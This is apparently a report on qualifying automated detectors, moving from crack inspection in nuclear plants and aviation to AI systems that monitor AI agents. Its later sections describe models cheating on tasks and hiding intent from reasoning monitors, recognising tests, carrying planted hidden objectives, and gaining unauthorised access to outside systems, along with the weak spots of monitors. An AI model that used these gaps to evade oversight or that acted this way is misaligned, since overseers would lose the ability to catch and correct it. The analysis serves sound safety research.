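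Mock-ups can affect crack detectors and people similarly. Suppose each set of mock-ups has a 50% chance of including a certain type of crack, and that readers trained on that type miss 2% of such cracks while others miss 50%. The table compares three ways to train two readers, assuming their errors are otherwise independent.

| Training | Each reader misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different set for each reader | 26% | 6.8% |
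| One set for both readers | 26% | 12.5% |
| Both sets for both readers | 14% | 6.3% |

Using the same single set for both readers, instead of separate sets, nearly doubles the shared misses, although each reader performs as well as before. Giving both readers all the examples works better here than keeping the sets apart, because it makes the gap less likely and so reduces both individual and shared misses. Popov and Littlewood similarly argue that one longer shared set of tests may be better than two shorter separate ones. Developers with few cracked specimens should therefore hesitate before withholding some from one model only to make it different.

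The comparison with debugging is imperfect. Popov and Littlewood assume that each test reveals every fault it triggers and that repairs introduce no new ones, but retraining a network can make it miss cracks it used to find.

A person and a model usually differ more than two models do. A tired analyst may overlook an obvious crack that the model flags, and an analyst who understands how sound travels may recognise a crack unlike any in the training set. Suppose that the model misses half of the hardest tenth of flaws and nothing else. The analyst also misses 5% of flaws overall, but this consists of 2.5% of all flaws, missed through inattention, and another 25% of the hardest tenth, missed because of gaps in training. The share of all flaws that both miss is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.275, or about 1.4%. This is better than the 2.5% for two similar models, but more than five times the 0.25% for independent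 errors.

The missed crack at Palisades shows how a gap in people's training could pass to a model. A model trained on the same examples as the analysts, mainly cracks on the outside of tubes, could also have misread this one, which was on the inside. If a model had learned from the analysts' labels, its training data would have marked the crack as harmless.

Differences in method offer more protection. Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of the theory by Littlewood and Miller for two development methods, A and B, with different patterns of difficulty:

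P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If each detector misses half of a different tenth of the flaws and nothing else, they never miss the same flaw, whereas independent detectors sometimes would. Popov and Littlewood doubt that negative covariance is likely in practice, but making a positive covariance smaller would still help. For inspection, this favours a second reading based on a different physical signal, such as eddy currents alongside ultrasound, over a second network that reads the same recording.

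Measuring the overlap directly would take a large trial. If two detectors miss the same 2.5% of flaws, a trial with 60 independent flaws has a 22% chance of containing no shared miss. Showing with 95% confidence that they both miss no more than 0.25% of flaws would take about 1,200 flaws without a shared miss. There is no easy substitute for these data. The NRC warns that one published method for scoring the diversity of digital safety systems lacks benchmarking, and that applicants shouldn't rely on it alone.

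Even a small trial can expose a serious problem. Suppose two readers examine the same 60 flaws and each misses three. If their misses were unrelated, they would share at least one about 14% of the time, but at least two only about 0.5% of the time. Two shared misses would therefore be strong evidence of a common weakness. A qualification body can make this comparison with little extra work if it records which flaws each reader missed as well as how many.

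## Aviation inspection, software tools and learning assurance

In aviation, how often an airline must repeat an inspection depends partly on how well the inspection finds cracks, so a weaker detector may still be acceptable if the airline inspects more often. Aviation also has established rules for software tools that check other software, and draft rules for developing learned systems, but neither set provides a settled way to approve a model that looks for damage on its own.

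### Damage tolerance and inspection intervals

Damage tolerance is the principle that a cracked structure must stay strong enough until an inspection finds the crack. Engineers assume that cracks will occur and calculate the critical size, at which the part could fail under the highest load it must withstand. They also estimate how many flights a crack takes to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably detect to the critical size. Inspectors must find the crack within that period, and a common rule sets the inspection interval at half of it to give them two chances.

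Engineers often use a90/95 as the detectable size. If a crack doubles in length every D flights, then

interval = ½ × D × log₂(critical size / a90/95)

Suppose the critical size is 25 mm and a crack doubles in length every 2,000 flights.

| a90/95 | Flights from detectable to critical size | Inspection interval | Inspections in 60,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm | 6,644 | 3,322 | about 18 |
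| 5 mm | 4,644 | 2,322 | about 26 |
| 10 mm | 2,644 | 1,322 | about 45 |

Each doubling of a90/95 shortens the inspection interval by 1,000 flights. Real cracks grow less regularly, so engineers use measured growth rates. The table also shows why an airline can't treat retraining a detector as a routine software update. If an update raised a90/95 from 2.5 to 5 mm and the airline kept inspecting every 3,322 flights, it could count on only one inspection in the window.

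The second inspection is valuable because cracks usually become easier to find as they grow. In the first row, a 2.5 mm crack that inspectors miss will be 7.9 mm long at the next inspection. If each inspection has a 10% chance of missing it and the errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. But if a frozen model misses 10% of cracks because it can't detect one type, whatever their size, both inspections will miss the same 10%.

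In *Aviation-Based Nondestructive Evaluation Data Analytics* (2023), Lindgren, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argues that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss, not the smallest it can find. Lindgren trained a small neural network on artificial data sets of 50 to 14,000 points with varying amounts of noise. More data and less noise reduced the average error, but with small data sets some errors were far larger than average even without noise. In an inspection, such an error could mean missing a large crack.

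There are rarely enough real cracks in aircraft to fix this, because engineers modify or replace a part when a fleet starts to develop many cracks in the same place.

### Approving drones and reviewing their photographs

The aircraft's manufacturer publishes the maintenance manual, the operator or its maintenance company carries out the work, and the national aviation authority oversees both. A new inspection method can be introduced through either the manufacturer or the operator, as Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* explains for drones that photograph the outside of an aircraft.

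An operator can add the drone to its own maintenance manual and show its aviation authority that the method is equivalent to a traditional inspection. One approval can cover every aircraft type in the fleet, but other airlines can't use it. Alternatively, the aircraft manufacturer can test the drone and list it in the aircraft's manual. This is slower because manufacturers usually work through one task or one aircraft type at a time, but every operator of that type can then use it. The manufacturer also takes on more of the responsibility.

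Delta Air Lines, which applied as an operator, ran an experiment comparing drone inspections with traditional ones across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types, and invited the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to watch. Delta submitted its data in autumn 2023, and the FAA accepted the method in early 2024. In Switzerland, the maintenance company Jet Aviation has approval for general visual and lightning-strike inspections. Airbus has approved drones from two makers, Mainblades and Donecle, and Boeing has added them to the manual for its 737.

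Aviation Week gives no detection rates from Delta's experiment. Such a comparison can't reveal damage that both methods missed unless the organisers place known damage on an aircraft beforehand.

Delta says its drones can photograph a narrow-body aircraft in under 90 minutes, whereas a manual inspection takes about 16 hours on average. But Delta's maintenance staff still review every photograph. According to Mainblades, people take 20 to 30 seconds to review each one, so 800 photographs would take 4.4 to 6.7 hours. Mainblades hopes AI assistance will cut this to less than 10 seconds a photograph. Donecle wants software to remove the "easy" images, perhaps 500 out of 1,000, so that technicians never need to open them.

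There appears to be no public record of a civil aviation authority approving automated damage detection without human review. Mainblades' chief executive told Aviation Week that current approvals required people to look at the photographs. Singapore's aviation authority had received no request to use AI in drone inspections, and said an applicant would have to show results similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's. Donecle did not expect fully qualified AI to complete inspection tasks until around 2028.

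European guidance on drone inspection also leaves out machine learning for now. EUROCAE, a standards body for aviation equipment, released a draft called ED-359 in September 2026 and took comments until 20 October. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-359* (2026), the draft covers lighting and other conditions inside and outside hangars, hardware and software design, training, and equivalence with traditional visual inspection. It excludes machine learning because the companies and organisations involved don't currently see it as a priority, though a later edition may add it. An airline that wants software to discard photographs will therefore have to agree with its authority on what evidence is needed.

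### What the rules ask of a tool that checks

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem in the programs that software teams use to write code and find errors in it. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires a team to qualify any tool that replaces or shortens a required step if nobody checks the tool's output. A companion standard, DO-330, describes the qualification work. Together they are probably the closest existing rules for machines that perform checks.

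DO-178C separates tools by the harm they could do. A code generator can insert an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a program that checks code against a style rule can only miss an error that is already there. DO-178C calls for more evidence for a checking tool if the team also uses its result to drop some other check. For example, a team might skip some tests because a program has proved that a calculation can never overflow.

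The amount of evidence also depends on the software's assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. In the table, tool qualification level 1 is the most demanding and level 5 the least.

| What the tool can do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, with its result used to drop other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
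| Miss an error, with no other checks dropped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 5, the team states what the tool must do and tests that it does so. Level 4 also requires evidence about how the developer specified and built the tool.

These standards don't cover an airline's inspection software, but their reasoning also applies to it. If a model marks suspected damage on photographs and an inspector still examines every photograph, the model can miss damage but doesn't formally remove any check. A model that sharpens or cleans up the photographs is more like a code generator, because it could erase a real crack or create a false one before the inspector sees the photograph.

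A model that decides which photographs an inspector sees is harder to classify. An inspector who looks at a photograph for lightning damage may also notice a missing fastener or a leak. Donecle's chief executive says technicians are very good at finding unexpected damage, while AI is better at finding small cracks and lightning strikes. If the model has learned to find only cracks and lightning strikes, discarding a photograph also removes the inspector's check for everything else. The model then belongs with tools whose results justify dropping other checks, although its developer could argue for the least demanding row because the model automates one check, reading the image, and drops no others.

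The comparison has limits. Even for the most critical software, DO-178C puts checking tools at levels 4 and 5, partly because other tests and reviews may catch what the tool misses. A photograph that nobody opens may get no other check until the next inspection. A tool that checks a style rule also applies a precise rule, so a tester can write cases that should pass and cases that should fail. "Find the damage" is not that precise, so to make it a useful requirement the airline would have to state a detection rate, a flaw size and a false-call rate, and then run a trial large enough to test them.

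### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is aviation's term for planned, documented control of a model's data, training and testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until binding rules exist. The paper's examples include detecting damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images, and scheduling corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has been used.

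Developers begin with the operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. For a drone inspection model, these might include aircraft types, paint colours, lighting, camera distance and whether the surface is wet. EASA distinguishes the domain of the whole system from the narrower one that developers design the learned part for. If the model can't handle wet surfaces, another part of the system has to detect the water or stop the inspection.

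Developers derive the data requirements from the operating domain. Labels must be correct, each image must be traceable to its source, and the training and test data must be independent of each other. The data must also be both complete and representative, and these two requirements can conflict. A data set that matches ordinary operations will contain very few cracks photographed in poor light. To cover that condition, developers have to include more such images than an airline would normally see, then account for the difference when they estimate performance in service.

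Training control means recording how the developers chose the model, its settings and the point at which they stopped training, so that others can repeat the work. Developers then test the trained model, and test it again after converting it for the computer that will run it, because the conversion can change its outputs. The usual development process is V-shaped, running from requirements down to code and back up through tests. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace* that EASA extends this into a W by adding steps for data management, training and the checks on both.

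EASA also asks for evidence of generalisation, meaning how well the model should do on data it has not seen. One simple bound uses a test set of n independent images. If the model gets a share e of them wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is no higher than

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 1,000 images and an error rate of 1%, the bound on overall error is 4.9%. If only 60 of the images show cracks and all ten errors are missed cracks, the model has missed one crack in six. Applying the same formula to the 60 cracks alone gives a miss rate of up to 32%. Overall accuracy and bounds on overall error are therefore poor guides to missed cracks. Both the 4.9% and 32% bounds also assume no distribution shift.

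The amount of human oversight depends on what the system does. At Level 1, AI assists a person by presenting information or supporting a decision. At Level 2, it can decide and act while a person directs or supervises it and can step in. Level 3 is advanced automation, with much less human involvement. A model that marks photographs for an inspector fits Level 1. A model that removes photographs before the inspector sees them fits less easily, because the inspector can't overrule those decisions. For the removed photographs, the model works more like Level 3, even if a person still signs off the inspection.

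### Where the rules stand

EASA drafted its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act and published them on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA had planned to issue it in 2026. The second proposal is likely to matter more for inspection if it sets requirements for maintenance organisations.

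EASA (2026) has released a draft of Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds Level 3 systems and further AI techniques. The comment period closed on 12 August.

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised models that stop learning before use. Developers can't use it for systems above assurance level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The organisations were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

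The standard is for equipment used in flight and air traffic control, so it wouldn't directly cover a crack detector in a hangar. Its limit is still relevant, because a missed crack in a critical part could destroy an aircraft, and the committee hasn't yet been willing to cover learned systems whose failure could do that. An airline could reduce the consequences of a miss by keeping a second, independent inspection.

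The FAA has published less guidance. It released Version I of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, and there appears to be no later version. The roadmap sets no dates, whereas EASA's has a timeline (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). Luettig and colleagues describe the FAA as working closely with applicants to gain experience before it writes detailed guidance. This could produce more practical rules, but until they are written, applicants can't easily tell how much evidence will be enough.

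### The Air Force's mixed approach

The US Air Force has used software to help read aircraft inspection data since 2004. Lindgren's *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* argues for combining learned models with two older methods. One follows rules that copy an inspector's steps, and the other uses physics to simulate the signal a flaw should produce and compares it with the recording. The Air Force laboratory's successful systems have usually combined at least two of the three methods, and people make the final decision about suspected flaws.

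Physics helps most with differences that engineers understand but can't cover with examples. Even in a simple joint between two fastened metal sheets, up to 22 factors can affect the signal, such as a tilted hole or the material of a shim. Two cracks of the same size can produce eddy-current signals that differ by more than 20% of the screen's height. Engineers can cover such differences with simulations checked against real measurements.

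The software that inspects composite wing and fuselage skins relies mainly on rules. Manufacturers have to scan each entire part with ultrasound, and they commonly reject separated layers more than a quarter of an inch across or porosity above 2%. The software checks several views of the data and highlights the areas that may fail. Another system, for rotating engine parts, uses simulation to distinguish signals caused by changes in the probe from those caused by flaws. As of 2023, it had not been formally validated.

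The hardest case was part of the wing structure of the C-130 transport aircraft, where ordinary features produce echoes similar to those from cracks. Engineers modelled the paths that sound takes through the part, then refined the software on more than 2,000 inspection opportunities from retired parts and mock-ups. The Air Force deployed the system in 2004, after a probability of detection (POD) study. Field teams collected the data, and an engineer reviewed the areas the software flagged.

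The C-130 system shows that an aviation organisation can validate software that narrows down what people examine. It is weaker evidence for neural networks, because it relied heavily on calculated features of the echoes, which engineers could inspect and explain. Lindgren also doesn't directly compare the mixed systems with a purely learned one, and says exact figures for the time saved on composites can't be published. The main argument for mixing methods is the shortage of real flaws, and it is a good argument as long as that shortage lasts.

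### Good process and proven detection

Supporters of process evidence can point out that a trial covers little of the operating domain. If each of the 22 factors in Lindgren's fastened joint had only two settings, there would be about 4.2 million combinations, too many for a trial with 60 cracks to sample properly. Records of the training and test data can at least show that the data include no tilted holes. They can also reveal faults that make a trial result misleading, such as scans of the same crack in both the training and test sets.

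Careful development can still produce a poor detector. *Developing and Qualifying an ML Application for MRO Assistance* (Ebel, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for detecting damage on blades from Siemens Energy's gas turbines, which are not aircraft engines. Inspectors had to pass a test before they could label images, and the team planned regular checks of their work. The qualification process had four stages, covering the data and model, the computer system, the user interface and the way people would work with it. The model's accuracy was 80.5% for spallation, in which pieces of the surface flake off, and 74.1% for material loss, but only 54.2% for surface cracks.

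The process required developers to add more labelled images if the model scored below 80%, so they should have done so after the crack result. The measured score exposed the problem, which records showing that the labellers were well trained would not have done. However, the score is itself flawed because the team treated human decisions as correct. If inspectors overlooked a crack, the model would be marked wrong for finding it and right for missing it.

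Luettig and colleagues found a similar gap in a different kind of system, which identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's computer from their electrical response. They showed that it complied with EASA's development process. They also assessed it with the Overarching Properties framework, which NASA and the FAA helped develop. Developers using this framework argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. In working through the argument, Luettig and colleagues found several weaknesses in the machine learning.

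In damage tolerance, only measurements on flaws can supply the a90/95 that sets an inspection interval. Process records help engineers decide where that figure applies. If the records show that a trial included no cracks under thick paint, an airline can exclude thickly painted parts, run another trial, or assume a larger detectable size for those parts. In the earlier example, assuming 10 mm instead of 2.5 mm would cut the interval from 3,322 flights to 1,322. The larger size would also need some evidence, because the model might miss cracks of every size under thick paint.

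## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines the behaviour or output of another AI system and flags problems. AI companies use monitors mainly on agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by writing code, running commands and operating other software. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so a monitor reads most of it and passes a small part to a person, much as a model that screens ultrasonic data does. No official scheme for qualifying AI monitors appears to exist, but developers have published some of the evidence that one would require.

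### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read a model's answers, its actions, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, to watch a stronger one for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

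Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitors most of the work that AI agents do for its staff. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads this work. One monitor receives only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and a second also receives the agent's instructions. A further stage removes common kinds of false alarm and summarises the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 of these a week.

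The monitor reads a record of the agent's work after the agent has acted. Analysts inspecting a reactor head also work from a recording, but the reactor stays shut down until they finish, whereas the agent keeps working. Anthropic accepts that this kind of monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

ENIQ regards qualification as impossible if nobody can specify which flaws to look for, and "misbehaviour" is much harder to specify than a crack running around a tube. Anthropic met this problem when it prompted a model to play a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, and gave its reasoning to the first monitor. The monitor flagged 72% of the passages. In some of the passages it did not flag, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted to catch the clearer cases of this, but another developer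 might count them as good behaviour. The test designer has to decide beforehand whether such passages count as misbehaviour, because that determines whether the monitor is wrong to pass them.

The stages of a monitoring system may also look for different things. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the next stage focuses on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. An inspection team would have the same problem if an analyst correctly marked a crack and a colleague removed the mark because they were looking for a different type.

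### Catch rates in seeded tests

For an AI monitor, the equivalent of a mock-up is a transcript of an agent's session that contains known misbehaviour. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of such cases. It gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, which it must complete without the monitor noticing. Monitors score transcripts with and without the side task. The best monitor tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area of 0.87 under its curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate.

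That area doesn't state how many cases the monitor catches at a false-alarm rate anyone could tolerate. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, then

catch rate = Φ[√2 × Φ⁻¹(area) + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For an area of 0.87, the catch rate would be about 48% if the monitor flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, and only 23% if it flagged 1%.

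Anthropic's figures for its second monitor are more useful because they include the share of ordinary traffic it flagged. Unlike the earlier version, the later one wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Transcripts | Flagged by earlier version | Flagged by later version |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts by a model that reasons in writing | 94% | 97% |
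| 69 completed side tasks from a Linux benchmark | 70% | 93% |
| Hard benchmark of 20 cases, each read three times | 90% | 87% |
| Seven real transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did better in most tests, but it also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. Part of the gain may therefore come from a lower threshold, as with the newer version of Trueflaw's detector.

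The samples are also small. Flagging 64 of the 69 Linux cases supports a catch rate of at least about 85% with 95% confidence, provided the cases are independent. Reading each of the hard benchmark's 20 cases three times does not enlarge the sample, and 17 catches out of 20 would support a rate of at least only about 66% at the same confidence. The catch rate on that benchmark fell from 87% to 63% when the transcripts were about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) longer. A certificate for this monitor would therefore have to state a maximum transcript length, much as US ultrasonic procedures state a maximum scan speed.

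The real transcripts are the most relevant, and the later version had one of its lowest results on them, though seven cases are too few to prove much. They may also overstate the monitor's performance. Anthropic says that other sources often identified such cases independently of the monitoring, which implies that the monitoring found some of them. Those cases would introduce the same verification bias as pipeline excavations. With artificial transcripts, a monitor may instead learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote them, as a network may learn the regularities of a crack simulator.

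### From flags to a person

Serious misbehaviour is probably rare, so most flags on ordinary traffic are false alarms, as they are when a flaw detector inspects mostly sound metal. Researchers can't read every flag, so Anthropic's next stage discards 95% of them. That stage's catch rate is therefore as important as the monitor's.

Anthropic tested that stage by inserting five staff-written transcripts of misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the process. That result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the catch rate is at least about 34%. The company did not run a similar test on the filter for the first monitor's flags. If a monitor catches 87% of cases and the filter keeps 80% of those, about 70% of all cases reach a researcher, who still has to recognise the problem from a summary.

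Anthropic argues that monitoring can work without catching every attempt, because a model that tried to cause serious harm would probably try more than once. If a monitor catches 60% of attempts and its misses are independent, it has a 94% chance of catching at least one of three attempts (1 − 0.4³).

Anthropic supports the premise with a calculation. Suppose a model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. The chance of exactly one attack is about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of either none or at least two. But that 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack, so among the cases with at least one attack, about 58% have only one. Anthropic reasonably adds that a model would be unlikely to hit this rate exactly. The more serious objection is that repetition helps little if the monitor can't recognise that kind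 of attack, just as a second inspection with the same frozen model helps little with a type of crack it always misses.

### Mistakes that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, suggests that language models' errors overlap substantially. It compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so a developer may gain less independence than expected by using a competitor's model as the monitor.

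Some of that agreement may come from the questions. A plausible wrong option would lead models with nothing else in common to make the same mistake, much as hard inputs caused programs written by different students to fail in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The overlap is no less harmful for this reason, but changing the monitor may not remove it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two very accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Their measure has the form

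similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they should agree on about 65% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8, plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

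Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Neither study measured whether monitors miss sabotage, which is a different task from answering or grading questions. But they give good reason to doubt that a monitor's errors are unrelated to those of the model it watches. By the shared-miss formula, even a modest overlap in errors can outweigh the expected benefit of a second check.

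Anthropic monitors Mythos Preview with a model from the same family. The company ran a few small tests of whether a model monitoring another copy of itself would overlook misbehaviour, and saw nothing concerning. However, Opus 4.6 graded most of the results, and Anthropic says the scenarios were probably not very realistic. A stronger test would give the same transcripts, containing planted misbehaviour, to monitors from different families and to people, then record which cases each one missed.

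### Planting a hidden objective

Some developers worry less about a single bad action than about a model that consistently pursues a hidden aim. The closest equivalent to a mock-up here is a model in which researchers have planted such an aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the planted aim.

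Three teams had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three found the objective that researchers had created in it. A fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. The trial was blind, and it showed that access matters a great deal. But it tested only one flaw, so the three successes are repeated results on a single case. The training data also included documents that the researchers had written to create the objective, which gave teams searching the data something definite to find. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

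Later exercises used more models. According to Anthropic, an automated audit identified seven of ten models that the company had instructed to behave oddly. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor picked out all three models trained to undermine the company and did not flag two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because an auditor that wrongly flagged three-quarters of sound models would still pass both about 6% of the time. In a third exercise, the audit rated four subtly misaligned models as worse than the normal versions, but a brief manual review also found some concerning behaviour in the normal versions, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. A mock-up programme would avoid this problem by first confirming that its unflawed specimens were sound.

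In the most recent exercise, the audit missed the planted behaviour, inserting errors into code, because it appeared only under conditions that the audit did not create. Anthropic says that its monitoring detects the behaviour when it occurs, and that the conditions don't arise in the way its staff currently use the model. This is a reasonable defence as long as usage stays the same. A nuclear certificate has the same kind of limit, but an engineer can usually list all the conditions that might change an echo, which nobody can do for a model's behaviour.

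### A model that recognises a test

A crack reflects sound in the same way during a qualification trial as during a routine inspection, but a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. The test would then overstate how well the model behaves in use.

The error can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A thousand tests would then show about one case of misbehaviour, or 0.1%. Running a million tests would only measure that misleading rate more precisely.

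*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), relays some of the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware that it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

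The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. OpenAI says its findings on evasion by the earlier Astra models come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Those tests measure the model's ability to evade monitoring when told to, but not how often it would do so unprompted. In other tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

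But awareness weakens those reassuring results. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, concluded that because of this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" of alignment or misalignment. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

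These problems directly distort estimates of how often a model misbehaves. They affect a monitor's measured catch rate less, because a seeded transcript already contains the misbehaviour. The measured catch rate would still be too high if models misbehave more obviously in tests than they would in ordinary use.

Anthropic has tried to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Researchers suppressed internal patterns in Mythos Preview that they associate with recognising a test, then repeated their automated audits. The model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence against a large hidden difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reveal such a difference if one existed.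 It relies mainly on records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. These records are more realistic than the audits but contain fewer extreme situations.

### Training a model to satisfy its monitor

Training can also change what a monitor is able to detect. Let m be the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour, d the monitor's catch rate and c its false-alarm rate. Then

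flag rate = m × d + (1 − m) × c

Suppose a developer penalises the model during training whenever the monitor raises a flag, and correct flags fall from 1.6% of transcripts to 0.4%. Either of two changes could produce this fall. The model may misbehave less, in 0.5% of transcripts instead of 2%, while the monitor still catches 80% of cases. Or the model may still misbehave in 2% of transcripts while the monitor's catch rate falls to 20%.

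When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that a monitor flagged, the model continued to cheat at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to. A fall in the rate of flagged reasoning is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the developer did not train the model against that monitor, or can measure the misbehaviour in some other way. One precaution is to keep a separate monitor out of training, as a qualification body keeps its test flaws from developers. This precaution is less effective if the two monitors respond to the same features.

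Developers know that training can encourage a model to evade monitoring, but they have not avoided the problem entirely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now monitors higher-risk training, which the company modified to avoid encouraging such evasion. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company has exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

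### Checking actions without uncovering aims

Just as a pipeline crew can dig up a suspected pit and measure it, people can check some of a monitor's flags, because actions leave traces. A server log shows whether an agent deleted a file, and another company can confirm that somebody entered its systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large check of this kind. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems because a set-up error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it came across another set of transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked, and in August it found a fourth incident there. The first search had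 missed this incident as an ultrasonic scan can miss a flaw in the gaps between its lines.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Because four is a small sample, we can only be 95% confident that the search catches at least about 47% of such incidents.

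Anthropic staff have also checked for misbehaviour that the monitor missed. They spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated audits, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the monitor's scores, and did not see many important misses. If they had read 500 random transcripts without finding a miss, they could say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed serious misbehaviour in fewer than about 0.6% of transcripts. With millions of transcripts, that would still allow for thousands of misses.

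Researchers can check an auditor's report against an objective they planted in a model, but they have no direct way to check a report on an ordinary model's aims. When an audit finds nothing, Anthropic says the model may have no harmful tendency, it may be hiding one, or the audit may not have created the conditions in which the tendency appears. The company considers the first explanation much more likely, largely because it believes that Mythos Preview could not reliably keep a secret across so many tests. That argument depends on an estimate of the model's ability to conceal things, which is also difficult to measure in a model that might be concealing something.

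### Versions that change within weeks

AI models can change faster than the steel that a frozen ultrasonic detector inspects. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, and reported changes in both awareness and evasion between the two models. A monitor that passed its tests on the first model could therefore face distribution shift on the second, even if nobody had changed the monitor.

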